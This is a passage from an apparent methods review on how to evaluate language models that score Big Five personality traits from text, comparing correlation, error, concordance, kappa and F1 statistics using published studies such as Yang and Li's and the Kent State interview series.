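Any model with a correlation below .5 has a negative R-squared if its scores match the questionnaire's mean and spread. At the correlations typical of this field, ideal rescaling brings the RMSE only a few percent below that of predicting the mean for everyone. The questionnaires themselves would not do well by this standard either. Rammstedt and colleagues found an average correlation of .56 between BFI-10 scores taken weeks apart. If the mean and spread stayed the same, using people's first scores to predict their second would give an R-squared of just .12.

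### Direct scoring and trained scoring of the same answers

Yang and Li show how far correlation and error can diverge in real data. Their 374 participants, mostly young employees (average age 24), filled in the BFI-2 about a day before recording their five answers about the picture. Speech-recognition software transcribed the answers, and Yang and Li scored the transcripts in four ways.

The simplest of the four methods counted words in 93 dictionary categories and trained a regression to predict the questionnaire scores from the counts. The second used embeddings instead of the counts. The third was direct scoring, in which GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek 3.2 read the answers and rated the traits zero-shot. The fourth was the two-stage method, called cue integration. A language model recorded details such as whether a remark described the speaker's own behaviour or an ideal, and a trained stage turned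 these records into trait scores. The researchers tested all the trained methods on people whose scores they had not used in training.

Yang and Li stretched the BFI-2 scores from the usual 1-to-5 scale to a 1-to-9 scale because the models gave mostly 3s and 4s on the shorter scale in a pilot. Halving the errors below converts them to points on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Method | Mean r, ignoring sign | Mean R² | Mean RMSE |
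|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | undefined | 0 | 1.91 |
| Word counts | .079 | −.005 | 1.91 |
| Embeddings | .118 | .011 | 1.89 |
| Direct scoring, GPT-5.4 | .198 | −.355 | 2.20 |
| Direct scoring, DeepSeek 3.2 | .167 | −.174 | 2.06 |
| Cue integration, GPT-5.4 | .231 | .037 | 1.87 |
| Cue integration, DeepSeek 3.2 | .264 | .073 | 1.83 |

The figures for the constant guess follow from the standard deviations that Yang and Li report. The regression on word counts had a lower error than GPT-5.4 because it had learned to predict scores near the average, much like Scorer B. The word counts had almost no relation to personality. Their correlations were slightly negative for agreeableness and openness, so averaging the correlations without their signs makes the relation look stronger than it was. GPT-5.4 ranked people more accurately, despite its larger error. Even the best method had an RMSE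 only about 4% lower than the constant guess.

Direct scoring worked much better for extraversion than for any other trait. GPT-5.4 reached r = .461 and R² = .073 for extraversion, but its R² was negative for the other four traits, down to −.689 for neuroticism. DeepSeek had the same pattern, with r = .466 and R² = .104 for extraversion.

A single R-squared for all five traits would have hidden these differences. *Representable but Unlearned* warns that a pooled R-squared need not equal any average of the separate ones, because pooling changes the baseline. In this sample, the average neuroticism score was 3.7, while the other four averages were between 5.6 and 6.1. Predicting those five averages for every participant, without using anything the participants said, would give a pooled R-squared of about .18 and a pooled correlation of about .43.

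### Errors at the extremes

Yang and Li also report signed errors, meaning the model's score minus the person's own, for participants with extreme self-report scores. They selected the bands with the worst distortion.

| Group | People | Self-report average | GPT-5.4 average (error) | DeepSeek 3.2 average (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreeableness | 38 | 2.4 | 6.8 (+4.4) | 6.7 (+4.3) |
| Low conscientiousness | 35 | 2.2 | 6.5 (+4.2) | 6.1 (+3.9) |
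| High neuroticism | 26 | 7.7 | 5.3 (−2.3) | 4.1 (−3.5) |
| High openness | 146 | 7.8 | 5.9 (−1.9) | 5.6 (−2.1) |

They read this as an "acceptable center" bias, in which the models avoid extreme scores and shift people's scores towards what is socially normal. They warn that a model can lower its MAE or RMSE by shrinking its scores towards the centre, which makes it look more accurate but erases the differences that matter most in practice, such as severe distress or very poor self-control. They think DeepSeek achieved its lower error this way.

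The word counts show that the warning is sound. Fujisaki and colleagues saw a similar effect when people predicted how much others would like a painting or a song. Averaging a person's own rating with their guess at public opinion lowered the squared error. The spread term improved consistently across both studies, but how closely the ratings followed other people's tastes did not.

The signed errors are weaker evidence of a bias specific to language models. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, called it a mistake to plot the difference between two measures against either one alone, because the difference will be related to each. Choosing people for their extreme self-report scores has the same effect, because any scorer that correlates imperfectly with self-report will, on average, place those people nearer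 the middle.

If the relation is a straight line, the published figures are enough to calculate the expected size of this effect. An imaginary scorer with GPT-5.4's correlation for agreeableness, .175, and exactly the questionnaire's mean and spread would have no tendency to avoid extremes. It would still give the 38 least agreeable people an average of about 5.5, an error of +3.1, which is 70% of GPT-5.4's error.

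Much of the remaining error seems to come from average scores being too high. GPT-5.4 gave those 38 people an average of 6.8, when the questionnaire average for the whole sample was 6.1. Since its agreeableness scores correlated positively with self-report, it presumably rated the others even higher, so its overall average was too high. Its neuroticism scores correlated with self-report at only r = .129, so they can hardly have separated the 26 most neurotic people from the rest. Yet it gave those 26 an average of 5.3, when the questionnaire average for the sample was 3.7. It therefore probably overestimated neuroticism in general by a point or so, although the signed error shows that it underestimated these 26 people. DeepSeek gave them 4.1, so its lower error on neuroticism may be due as much to a more accurate average as to shrinkage.

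Models that estimate people's ages from brain scans have the same problem. They overestimate the age of young people and underestimate that of older people, which researchers treat as a statistical artefact. *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* describes a common correction, which raised the correlation between estimated and actual age from .87 to .92 in 179 people. But the formula uses each person's actual age, so the corrected estimate partly contains the value it is meant to predict. A personality study that adjusted a model's scores using the same people's self-report scores would likewise improve its results without making the model any better at judging personality.

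### How much of the gap is calibration?

Direct scoring had no trained stage, so some of cue integration's advantage may come from calibration alone. Yang and Li left open whether rescaling the direct scores afterwards would help, but their published correlations and standard deviations allow a rough estimate, which is not in their paper. The best straight-line rescaling leaves only the third term of the second split, so the RMSE becomes s√(1 − r²). For GPT-5.4 and extraversion, that is 2.005 × √(1 − .461²) = 1.78.

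| Trait | GPT-5.4: direct | GPT-5.4: direct, rescaled | GPT-5.4: cue integration | DeepSeek: direct | DeepSeek: direct, rescaled | DeepSeek: cue integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 1.93 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.90 | 1.77 | 1.80 |
| Agreeableness | 2.34 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.26 | 1.86 | 1.92 | 2.11 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Neuroticism | 2.29 | 1.75 | 1.74 | 2.02 | 1.76 | 1.73 |
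| Openness | 2.18 | 1.90 | 1.91 | 2.03 | 1.90 | 1.89 |
| Average | 2.20 | 1.85 | 1.87 | 2.06 | 1.85 | 1.83 |

The rescaled columns are calculated values, and they slightly understate the error because the rescaling is fitted and tested on the same people. With two fitted numbers per trait and 374 people, testing on new people would add only about .01 to the error.

Rescaling alone would close nearly all of the gap in error. With GPT-5.4, the rescaled direct scores match the trained method on extraversion and do slightly better on average. With DeepSeek, rescaling removes about nine-tenths of the difference. Most of cue integration's apparent advantage in RMSE and R-squared came from training on questionnaire scores.

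Conscientiousness is the clearest exception. Neither model's rescaled scores have an RMSE as low as the 1.80 that cue integration achieved with DeepSeek, because rescaling cannot change the order of people, and direct scoring got hardly any of that order right. DeepSeek's correlation rose from .036 with direct scoring to .289 with cue integration, a real gain in information that could come from the sorting, the training or both. Cue integration with GPT-5.4 also raised the correlation, from .091 to .185, but its RMSE of 1.92 was still worse than that of the constant guess.

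Judged by squared error, GPT-5.4's conscientiousness scores were also spread much too widely, which complicates the idea that direct scoring failed because it avoided extremes. On the same straight-line assumption, their spread was about 70% of the questionnaire scores' spread, but with r = .091, squared error is lowest at 9%.

### Correcting the level and spread

A correction from one study may not suit another. GPT-5.4 seems to have overestimated agreeableness and conscientiousness in the workplace answers, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro clearly underestimated both traits in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*. Both models also overestimated extraversion, Gemini more so, while GPT-4o's averages for neuroticism and openness nearly matched self-report. The models, texts and participants all differed between the studies, and any of these could explain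 the different results. For example, people at a workplace training session have more reason to sound dutiful than people posting online.

The spread of model scores also varies from study to study. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which language models avoided the ends of a rating scale, mostly when judging summaries, dialogue and other generated text. But in Matšenas and colleagues' study of 33 people, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores for openness and extraversion varied more than the questionnaire scores did. Researchers therefore need to compare model scores with questionnaire scores for some people like those they plan to study, using the same model and prompt.

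The simplest correction is a straight line, but *ActTraitBench* (2026) uses a more flexible one called quantile mapping. It finds where a score falls among all the scores from the language-model judge, then replaces it with the average human BFI-2 score in the corresponding range of percentiles. If a 6.8 is only a middling score for the model, it becomes a middling human score. This reproduces the human mean, spread and lopsidedness, and it doesn't need a text and a questionnaire from the same people. However, it barely changes how people rank, so the wrong people can still have the high and low scores even when the distribution looks human. It also spreads weakly informative scores across the full human range, which at r = .3 gives an R-squared of about −.40 (see the table above).

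### Could the model replace the questionnaire?

Bland and Altman proposed limits of agreement to help researchers judge whether a new instrument can replace an old one. The researcher subtracts one measurement from the other for each person, and the limits are the average difference plus or minus two standard deviations of the differences. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them should fall between these limits. The researcher decides, ideally in advance, whether a disagreement of that size would matter.

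Their example compares two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Readings from 17 people correlated at .94 and differed on average by only 2 litres per minute, but the limits ran from about −80 to +76 litres per minute, which they considered unacceptable for clinical purposes. In the five-person example, the limits are −.9 to 3.9 points for Scorer A and −3.2 to 3.2 for Scorer B, so neither scorer could replace the questionnaire in its current form. Plotted against the average of the two measures, Scorer A's differences would fall exactly on a straight line, which indicates that rescaling will correct them.

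Limits of agreement make it easy to see how large the errors for individuals are. For extraversion, the lowest RMSE in Yang and Li's study was 1.78, or .89 on the BFI-2's own scale. If the average error was near zero, as it should be after training, the limits are about 1.8 points either way. Someone the method scores at 3 could plausibly have a questionnaire score from 1.2 to 4.8, on a scale that runs from 1 to 5. Some of that disagreement comes from the questionnaire, because, as Bland and Altman point out, even a perfect new method will not agree with an old one that gives variable readings.

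Lin's concordance coefficient compresses level, spread and correlation into one number. In the notation used above, it is

2rms / (m² + s² + d²)

The concordance coefficient equals r when the two sets of scores have the same mean and spread, and is closer to zero otherwise. Scorer A gets .23 and Scorer B gets 0, so the coefficient at least ranks the informative scorer higher. It also penalizes the shrinkage that squared error rewards. A model with r = .3 and the questionnaire's mean and spread has a concordance of .30 and an R-squared of −.40. Shrinking the spread of its scores to minimize squared error raises R-squared to .09 but lowers the concordance to .17.

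Kim and Lee (2022), in *A novel graphical evaluation of agreement*, recommend limits of agreement if the acceptable size of a difference is known, and otherwise a scaled index such as Lin's. Personality scores mostly call for the scaled index, since psychologists have no agreed tolerance for them. But a scaled index, like r, depends on how much the people in the sample differ from one another. Kim and Lee calculate a concordance of .943 for the breathing meters, well above the .75 they count as excellent, although the meters' readings differ too much for clinical use. The concordance is high because the people in that sample differed from one another by much more than the meters did. It is better to report the limits of agreement as well, in questionnaire points, so that readers can judge what difference is acceptable for their own purpose.

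### When the level matters

Many research purposes require only the order of the scores and the relative distances between them. A psychologist who correlates extraversion with the number of friends people have will get the same result from Scorer A's scores as from the questionnaire. An employer who interviews the top ten applicants needs only the ranking. A comparison of group averages can still be accurate when the scores are too high or too low overall, provided the model is wrong by the same amount in both groups and both are scored with the same model and prompt.

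The level of the scores matters when someone compares them with a fixed number. Clinical norms and selection cut-offs usually come from questionnaires, and a model's raw scores aren't on the same scale. If the cut-off for high extraversion were 3.5, Scorer A would place all five people above it, including the most introverted. Researchers can build separate norms for the model by scoring a large reference sample with the same model and prompt, then reporting where each new person falls within that sample. This corrects the level but not a low correlation.

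Suppose the cut-off is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which about 7% of people exceed on the questionnaire, and the model's scores correlate .3 with the questionnaire scores. If the researcher shrinks the model's scores to minimize squared error, practically nobody will pass the cut-off, because passing would require a model score five standard deviations above the model's average. If the researcher instead stretches the scores to match the questionnaire's spread, about 7% of people will pass, but with normally distributed scores, only about one in six of them will be above the cut-off on the questionnaire.

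## Agreement on low, moderate and high categories

People often treat personality scores as categories. For example, a recruiter shortlists everyone above a cutoff, or a coach tells a client that their extraversion is low. Some researchers therefore sort both the model's scores and the self-report scores into low, moderate and high, and count how often the two categories match.

Researchers first have to decide where to divide the scores into low, moderate and high. They can choose fixed points, such as 2.5 and 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, or cut by rank so that each category holds a third of the sample. Fixed points can leave one category nearly empty. With cuts by rank, "high" only means high for that sample. Under either method, people close to a cut can easily change category, and on the BFI-10 a single changed answer can be enough. Researchers also have to specify whether a score exactly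 on a cut, such as 3.5, belongs to the category below or above it.

### Exact matches and near misses

Exact match is the percentage of people whom the model puts in the same category as the questionnaire. Off-by-one accuracy also accepts a neighbouring category. Cutting the five-person example at 2.5 and 3.5 gives these results:

| Person | Self-report | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | high | moderate |
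| 2 | low | high | moderate |
| 3 | moderate | high | moderate |
| 4 | high | high | moderate |
| 5 | high | high | moderate |
| Exact match | | 40% | 20% |
| Off-by-one accuracy | | 60% | 100% |

With only three categories, the off-by-one test counts an answer as wrong only if it rates a low person high or a high person low. Scorer B therefore scores 100% on any sample, as does any model that always answers "moderate", because that category is next to both of the others.

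Random guessing also scores well on off-by-one accuracy. If the questionnaire puts a third of people in each category and the model guesses each category a third of the time, it will guess low for high one time in nine and high for low one time in nine. The other 7/9, or 78%, count as correct. If half the people are moderate and a quarter are at each end, a model that guesses in those proportions gets 87.5%. An off-by-one accuracy of 85% may therefore be no better than chance. The statistic is more useful on longer scales, because random guessing gets only 52% with five equally common categories.

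### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p is the proportion of people in matching categories, and pₑ is the proportion that would match if the two sets of categories were unrelated. For each category, the proportion of people the questionnaire puts there is multiplied by the proportion the model puts there, and pₑ is the sum of these products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

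Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example in which researchers asked 94 schoolchildren whether they had ever smoked, once on a form and once in an interview. The two answers matched for 91.5% of the children. Since 63 children said yes on the form and 67 in the interview, 57.2% would be expected to match by chance. Kappa is therefore (.915 − .572)/(1 − .572) = .80.

Scorer A and Scorer B both have a kappa of 0. Scorer A rates all five people high, but only two are high on the questionnaire, so p and pₑ are both .4. For Scorer B, both are .2. Any scorer that puts everyone in one category gets a kappa of 0. That is a fair assessment of Scorer B but not of Scorer A, whose scores rank all five people correctly before they are cut into categories. Rescaling those scores before cutting them would raise Scorer A's kappa to 1. A low kappa can therefore come from poor calibration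 as well as from a lack of information, and telling the two apart requires the uncut scores.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Each kind of disagreement gets a weight w, and the formula compares the total observed disagreement with the total expected by chance:

κ_w = 1 − Σwp / Σwpₑ

In this version, p and pₑ are the observed and expected proportions for each pair of categories. Matches have a weight of 0 and neighbouring categories a weight of 1. Confusing low with high has a weight of 2 under linear weighting or 4 under quadratic weighting. If the categories are numbered 1, 2 and 3, quadratic weighted kappa equals Lin's concordance coefficient for those numbers. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses but, unlike off-by-one accuracy, still gives a score of 0 to a model that always answers "moderate".

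The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. In an example from the University of York's notes *Cohen's Kappa*, a health visitor and a general practitioner rated the physical health of 366 people on four levels from poor to excellent. Kappa is .13 unweighted, .23 with linear weights and .35 with quadratic weights. The notes recommend choosing the weights before looking at the data and reporting them.

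The correlation determines these statistics if both sets of scores are normally distributed and the researcher divides each set into categories by rank within that set. The table gives calculated values for equal thirds and, in the last column, for a split at the median.

| r | Exact match | Off-by-one accuracy | Kappa | Quadratic weighted kappa | Kappa, median split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 78% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
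| .3 | 42% | 86% | .13 | .24 | .19 |
| .5 | 49% | 91% | .24 | .41 | .33 |
| .7 | 58% | 96% | .38 | .59 | .49 |

At r = .3, a typical correlation in this field, a model can have an off-by-one accuracy of 86% and a kappa of .13. Under the same assumptions, at the BFI-10's retest correlation of .56, only 52% of people would fall in the same third both times, and kappa would be .27.

### When one category is much more common

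Kappa depends on how many people fall into each category. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates two puzzling results of this, which Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. Suppose two raters answer yes or no about 100 people and agree on 85. If each says yes about half the time, kappa is .70. If one says yes to 85 people and the other to 90, kappa is only .32, because they would agree on 78% of people by chance instead of 50%.

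Kappa can also be higher when raters use the categories at different rates. Two raters who agree on 60 people out of 100 get a kappa of .13 if they say yes 60 and 70 times, but .26 if they say yes 60 and 30 times. The second pair would agree less often by chance, so the same 60 matches produce a higher kappa. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves the general result. A model that calls far too many people agreeable may therefore have a kappa at least as high as that of a less biased model with the same exact match. Researchers can reveal the bias by reporting how often the model and the questionnaire assigned each category.

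De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, reply that kappa should depend on the sample, because it measures how well raters distinguish between the people in that sample. In their example, two rheumatologists judge whether joint damage has progressed in 46 patients and agree on 38. Kappa is .45 if about 80% of the judgments are "progression" and .63 if 37% are. De Vet and colleagues argue that a doctor with one patient needs to know how likely a colleague is to agree with a particular answer. In the group where progression is common, that probability is 89% for "progression" but only 56% for "no progression". Cicchetti and Feinstein also proposed reporting agreement separately for each category.

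*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes another objection to kappa, that it calculates chance agreement as if raters were always guessing. When most people really do belong in one category, two experts who correctly place them there get little credit for agreeing. Gwet's AC1, a popular alternative, gives a very low estimate of chance agreement when one category dominates. If both raters say yes 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82% under kappa's formula and 18% under AC1's.

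AC1 is risky for testing a language model because a poor model might always give the most common answer, and its AC1 can be high even then. Suppose 90% of people are high on a trait according to the questionnaire, and a model answers "high" for everyone, regardless of the text. Its kappa is 0, but its AC1 is .89 and its B-statistic, which Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer to kappa, is .90. Vach and Gerke point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that AC1 and kappa compare the observed agreement with conceptually different things. Kappa's comparison is more relevant for deciding whether a model has learned anything about individuals.

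### Cut points and verbal labels

Moving or removing a cut changes kappa even if nobody's score changes. In the York example of physical health, merging "poor" with "fair" raises kappa from .13 to .19, and merging "good" with "excellent" as well raises it to .31. Merging doesn't always raise kappa. In the table of calculated values, two categories give a higher kappa than three, but a cut that separates a small group at one end of the scale would generally give a lower one. Kappas from studies with different cuts are therefore not comparable.

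Many papers attach a verbal label to kappa, usually from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, .21 to .40 is "fair", .41 to .60 "moderate", .61 to .80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. Bland prefers a version by Altman that replaces "substantial" with "good", but points out that the agreement needed depends on what the ratings are for.

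The label for the same scores can also depend on the statistic used. When scores correlate at r = .5 and are split into equal thirds, the calculated kappa is "fair" without weights and "moderate" with quadratic weights. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of raters judging schizoid personality disorder had "moderate" agreement by kappa (.565) and "substantial" agreement by AC1 (.757). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using Landis and Koch's labels for AC1.

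In small samples, the confidence interval for kappa can span several labels. Bland gives the standard error of kappa as √(p(1 − p)/(n(1 − pₑ)²)), where n is the number of people. For a kappa of .13 with equal thirds, the 95% confidence interval with 33 people is about −.12 to .38, which runs from worse than chance to nearly "moderate". With 1,000 people, it is about .08 to .18.

### What a cut throws away

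Suppose four people score 2.0, 2.9, 3.1 and 4.0 on extraversion, and a researcher splits them at 3. The person at 2.9 then counts as identical to the one at 2.0 and completely different from the one at 3.1. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) objects to splitting because it discards most of the information about differences between people that researchers worked hard to measure precisely.

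They also calculate that, for normally distributed scores, splitting one variable at the median multiplies its correlation with another by about .80, so a true correlation of .40 becomes .32. In a standard significance test, this has about the same effect as discarding 36% of the participants. Splitting both variables, as a study does when it compares a model's "high" and "low" labels with those from a questionnaire, lowers the correlation to .26. Splitting further from the median lowers it more.

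Splitting a variable in two occasionally strengthens a correlation by chance. When MacCallum and colleagues simulated samples of 50 people with a true correlation of .30, splitting one variable raised the observed correlation in 24% of the samples. A stronger correlation after splitting is therefore not evidence that the trait comes in two types. Streiner (2002), in *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, accepts splitting if a variable is highly skewed or not linearly related to another variable. MacCallum and colleagues prefer to transform the scores or fit a curve even in those cases.

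Categories make more sense when the decision is categorical. An employer who interviews everyone above a cutoff score needs to know how many people the model puts on the wrong side of it. But that is a reason to test the model at the employer's own cutoff, in addition to reporting its performance on the full scale.

### Accuracy, F1 and recall

Computer scientists usually test two categories, such as "trait present" and "trait absent", and use their own set of statistics. Accuracy is another name for exact match. Recall for a category is the proportion of people truly in it whom the model finds, and precision is the proportion of people the model puts there who belong. F1 combines the two for one category:

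F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores. A category's F1 score is algebraically the same as its specific agreement, the measure de Vet and colleagues recommend for doctors.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) show in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* how misleading the summary figures can be. They tested GPT-4 and four much smaller open models (Phi-3, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) on three collections of text: 2,467 student essays, the combined posts of 255 Facebook users, and 14,221 Reddit posts. The models had to classify each trait as present or absent in a text. All five received a simple prompt, and the four open models also received a longer one that described the trait and listed typical adjectives for it. Combining models, prompts, collections and traits gave 135 experiments.

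| GPT-4 on openness | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Recall, present | Recall, absent | Accuracy of always answering "present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 54% | .50 | 79% | 26% | 51% |
| Facebook posts | 63% | .52 | 79% | 24% | 70% |

GPT-4 was more accurate on the Facebook posts than on the essays, but a program that answered "present" every time would have done better, because 70% of the Facebook users were in that category. Its recall figures are nearly the same in both collections and show that it classified most people as open whether or not they were. Kappa, calculated from the published figures, is between .05 and .06 for the essays and about .04 for the Facebook posts. Llama 3.1 was even more lopsided on neuroticism in the essays. It correctly classified 96% of the writers who had the trait and 9% of those who did not, for an accuracy of 52%.

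The prompt may have caused part of GPT-4's bias. GPT-4 had to answer 1 for "high or moderate levels" of a trait and 0 for low levels, whereas the essay labels divide the writers roughly in half. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would have put many writers from the lower half in the "present" category. With the simple prompt, the open models had to judge only whether the trait was present. With the longer prompt, their recall usually rose for "present" and fell for "absent", so the wording affected how readily they classified a trait as present.

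It also matters where the questionnaire scores are divided into categories. For the Reddit posts, Di Cursi and colleagues counted a trait as present only if the person who wrote the post scored high on it. This put 18% of posts in the "present" category for conscientiousness, so always answering "absent" would be 82% accurate.

Only 13 of the 135 experiments reached an F1 of .5 for both categories. That threshold is low, because tossing a coin for each text would come close to it when the categories are equally common. Mistral had the best result when given the longer prompt, with recalls of 62% and 60% for agreeableness in the Facebook posts. Its kappa works out at about .22 (95% confidence interval roughly .10 to .34). This result is probably partly due to luck, because it is the best of 135.

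Failed answers can distort these statistics too. With the simple prompt, Phi-3 gave no usable answer for more than 80% of the essays on average, and the researchers excluded those essays when calculating accuracy. Its accuracy scores for that prompt therefore describe an unusual minority of the essays. The longer prompt solved the problem.

Di Cursi and colleagues conclude that current models are not ready to predict personality in this way without further training. They tested GPT-4 and models with at most 8 billion parameters, all far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Their advice to report recall for each category applies to models of any strength.

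### Letters from 155 Czechs

An earlier study found the same kind of lopsided error with three categories, and it included human judges. In *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2024) asked 155 Czech adults and teenagers over 15 to fill in the 44-item BFI and write four short letters: a job application, an invitation from a holiday, a complaint and an apology. Someone close to each participant also filled in the questionnaire about them. Two trained raters without psychology degrees scored the letters, as did the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 with four different prompts. The researchers then sorted all the scores into low, neutral and high.

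The table gives the percentage of letters for which each judge chose the author's self-reported category, which is the recall for that category. Each author contributed four letters, so the 40 letters from people low in agreeableness come from only ten people.

| Self-report category | Letters | Partner | Two raters | GPT-3.5, range over four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low extraversion | 168 | 38% | 34%, 19% | 0–8% |
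| High extraversion | 260 | 88% | 58%, 31% | 70–87% |
| Low agreeableness | 40 | 40% | 25%, 30% | 5–15% |
| High agreeableness | 384 | 70% | 66%, 33% | 84–91% |
| Low neuroticism | 204 | 41% | 17%, 21% | 31–59% |
| High neuroticism | 200 | 70% | 60%, 41% | 6–31% |

GPT-3.5 did well on people with socially desirable scores and missed most of the others. With one prompt, it identified none of the 168 letters by introverts as written by introverts. Derner and colleagues call this a positivity bias and suggest it may come from training on human feedback, which favours positive or neutral replies. The letters probably contributed, since people applying for a job or apologizing to a friend try to make a good impression. But human raters found many more of the neurotic writers from the same letters, so the letters cannot fully explain the bias.

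"Positivity bias" is a slightly misleading description of GPT-3.5's agreeableness scores. Its average scores were between 2.74 and 2.83 on a scale from 0 to 4, close to the self-report average of 2.73. The scores were too narrowly spread rather than too high on average. GPT-3.5 gave most letters a 3, which counted as high.

That habit made GPT-3.5 look better than the partners on other statistics. With the plainest prompt, its RMSE for agreeableness was .94, compared with 1.03 for the partners, even though it recognized only 5% of the least agreeable people and the partners recognized 40%. Answering 3 for every letter would have given a lower RMSE than either, about .87. It would also have given an F1 of .76 for the high category, because 62% of the letters came from people in that category. Rank correlations with self-report were mostly weak for both GPT-3.5 and the human raters.

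## One set of interviews judged by every statistic

Between January 2025 and October 2026, researchers at Kent State University in Ohio published a series of studies in which language models scored people's personalities from one collection of interviews. They reported correlations, errors and agreement on categories for the same people, so differences in the texts or the questionnaire can't explain conflicting results among these statistics. They later trained models on the interviews and reached much higher correlations than most studies in this field.

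### The pilot

The first paper in the series, *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on interviews with 102 people, 96 of them men. Interviewers asked what they had done the day before, what a recent challenge had been like, how they were coping with it, and what else had recently gone badly or well. People spoke for up to three minutes on each of the five questions. The researchers compared the models' scores with BFI-10 scores.

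The researchers prompted the models in two ways. In one prompt, they listed facets of each trait, such as order and self-discipline for conscientiousness, and asked for five trait scores. In the other, they asked the model to rate the person on the ten BFI-10 statements, then calculated the trait scores from those ratings. In the table, r is for the trait scores a model gave directly, and the gap is the distance between the model's average score and the average self-report score.

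| Trait | GPT-4o: r | GPT-4o: gap, direct | GPT-4o: gap, via statements | GPT-4o mini: r | GPT-4o mini: gap, direct | GPT-4o mini: gap, via statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .14 | .38 | .09 | .19 | .16 | .29 |
| Conscientiousness | −.06 | .35 | .30 | −.02 | .16 | .48 |
| Extraversion | .10 | .51 | .60 | .15 | .58 | .25 |
| Agreeableness | .18 | .15 | .05 | −.06 | .34 | .10 |
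| Neuroticism | .03 | .99 | .85 | −.09 | .85 | .71 |

With 102 people, a correlation has to reach about .20 to be distinguishable from zero, and none of the ten did. Zhu and colleagues relied mainly on the gaps, which they treated as a measure of accuracy, and concluded that rating the BFI-10 statements first gave better results. The gap shrank in seven of the ten comparisons and grew in the other three. They list GPT-4o's extraversion scores among the improvements, although the gap there grew from .51 to .60.

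Small gaps would be weak evidence anyway, since even Scorer B has a gap of zero. The pilot therefore can't show which prompt was more accurate about individuals.

### The larger study

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), a preprint released in July 2025, uses interviews with 555 American adults. The journal version, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), came out in December and added a fourth model. Both versions analyse the 518 people with complete BFI-10 scores.

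The participants came from earlier research on how people adjust to hard or changing circumstances. The interview had the same five parts as in the pilot, but the challenge varied by person. The article's supplement, *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), gives examples such as the strain of emergency work, a chronic illness or injury, and the problems of early adulthood.

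The four models were GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, all far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A zero-shot prompt asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each trait, with half points allowed. A chain-of-thought prompt told the model to reason in steps first, by summarizing the tone and themes, identifying clues to each trait, and justifying the scores. The models also rated people on the ten BFI-10 statements. The preprint gives the step-by-step instructions under both headings, while the supplement gives a plain zero-shot prompt. The correlations are the same in both versions, so the preprint probably shows the wrong zero-shot prompt.

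Before giving the models the transcripts, the researchers removed punctuation and a standard list of common English words. The list includes "no" and "not", so a statement such as "I was not nervous" could lose its meaning. But this probably did not cause the weak results. When the same group later gave GPT-5 mini the interviews in conversational form, with the interviewer's prompts left in, its correlation for conscientiousness was .16, compared with .20 before, and the correlations for the other four traits stayed close to zero.

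To compare categories, Zhu and colleagues counted questionnaire scores of 1 to 2 as low, 3 as moderate and 4 to 5 as high. They divided the models' scores at 2.5 and 3.5, placing a score exactly on either cutoff in the higher category. The table gives the journal version's lowest and highest trait-level results across all four models and both prompts.

| Statistic | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
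| r | −.11 (GPT-5 mini, extraversion) | .25 (GPT-4.1 mini, conscientiousness) |
| MAE | .54 (GPT-4.1 mini, openness) | 1.68 (Llama, agreeableness) |
| RMSE | .74 (GPT-4.1 mini, openness) | 1.95 (Llama, agreeableness) |
| Exact match | 23% (Llama, agreeableness and neuroticism) | 49% (GPT-4.1 mini, openness) |
| Off-by-one accuracy | 57% (GPT-5 mini, agreeableness) | 100% (Llama, three traits) |
| Kappa | −.07 (GPT-5 mini, extraversion) | .11 (GPT-4.1 mini, conscientiousness) |

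The highest correlation in the study was .27, for GPT-4.1 mini on the statement "tends to be lazy". The MAE was above one point in 27 of the 40 combinations of model, prompt and trait. Off-by-one accuracy was above 70% for most traits, but random guessing can reach 78%.

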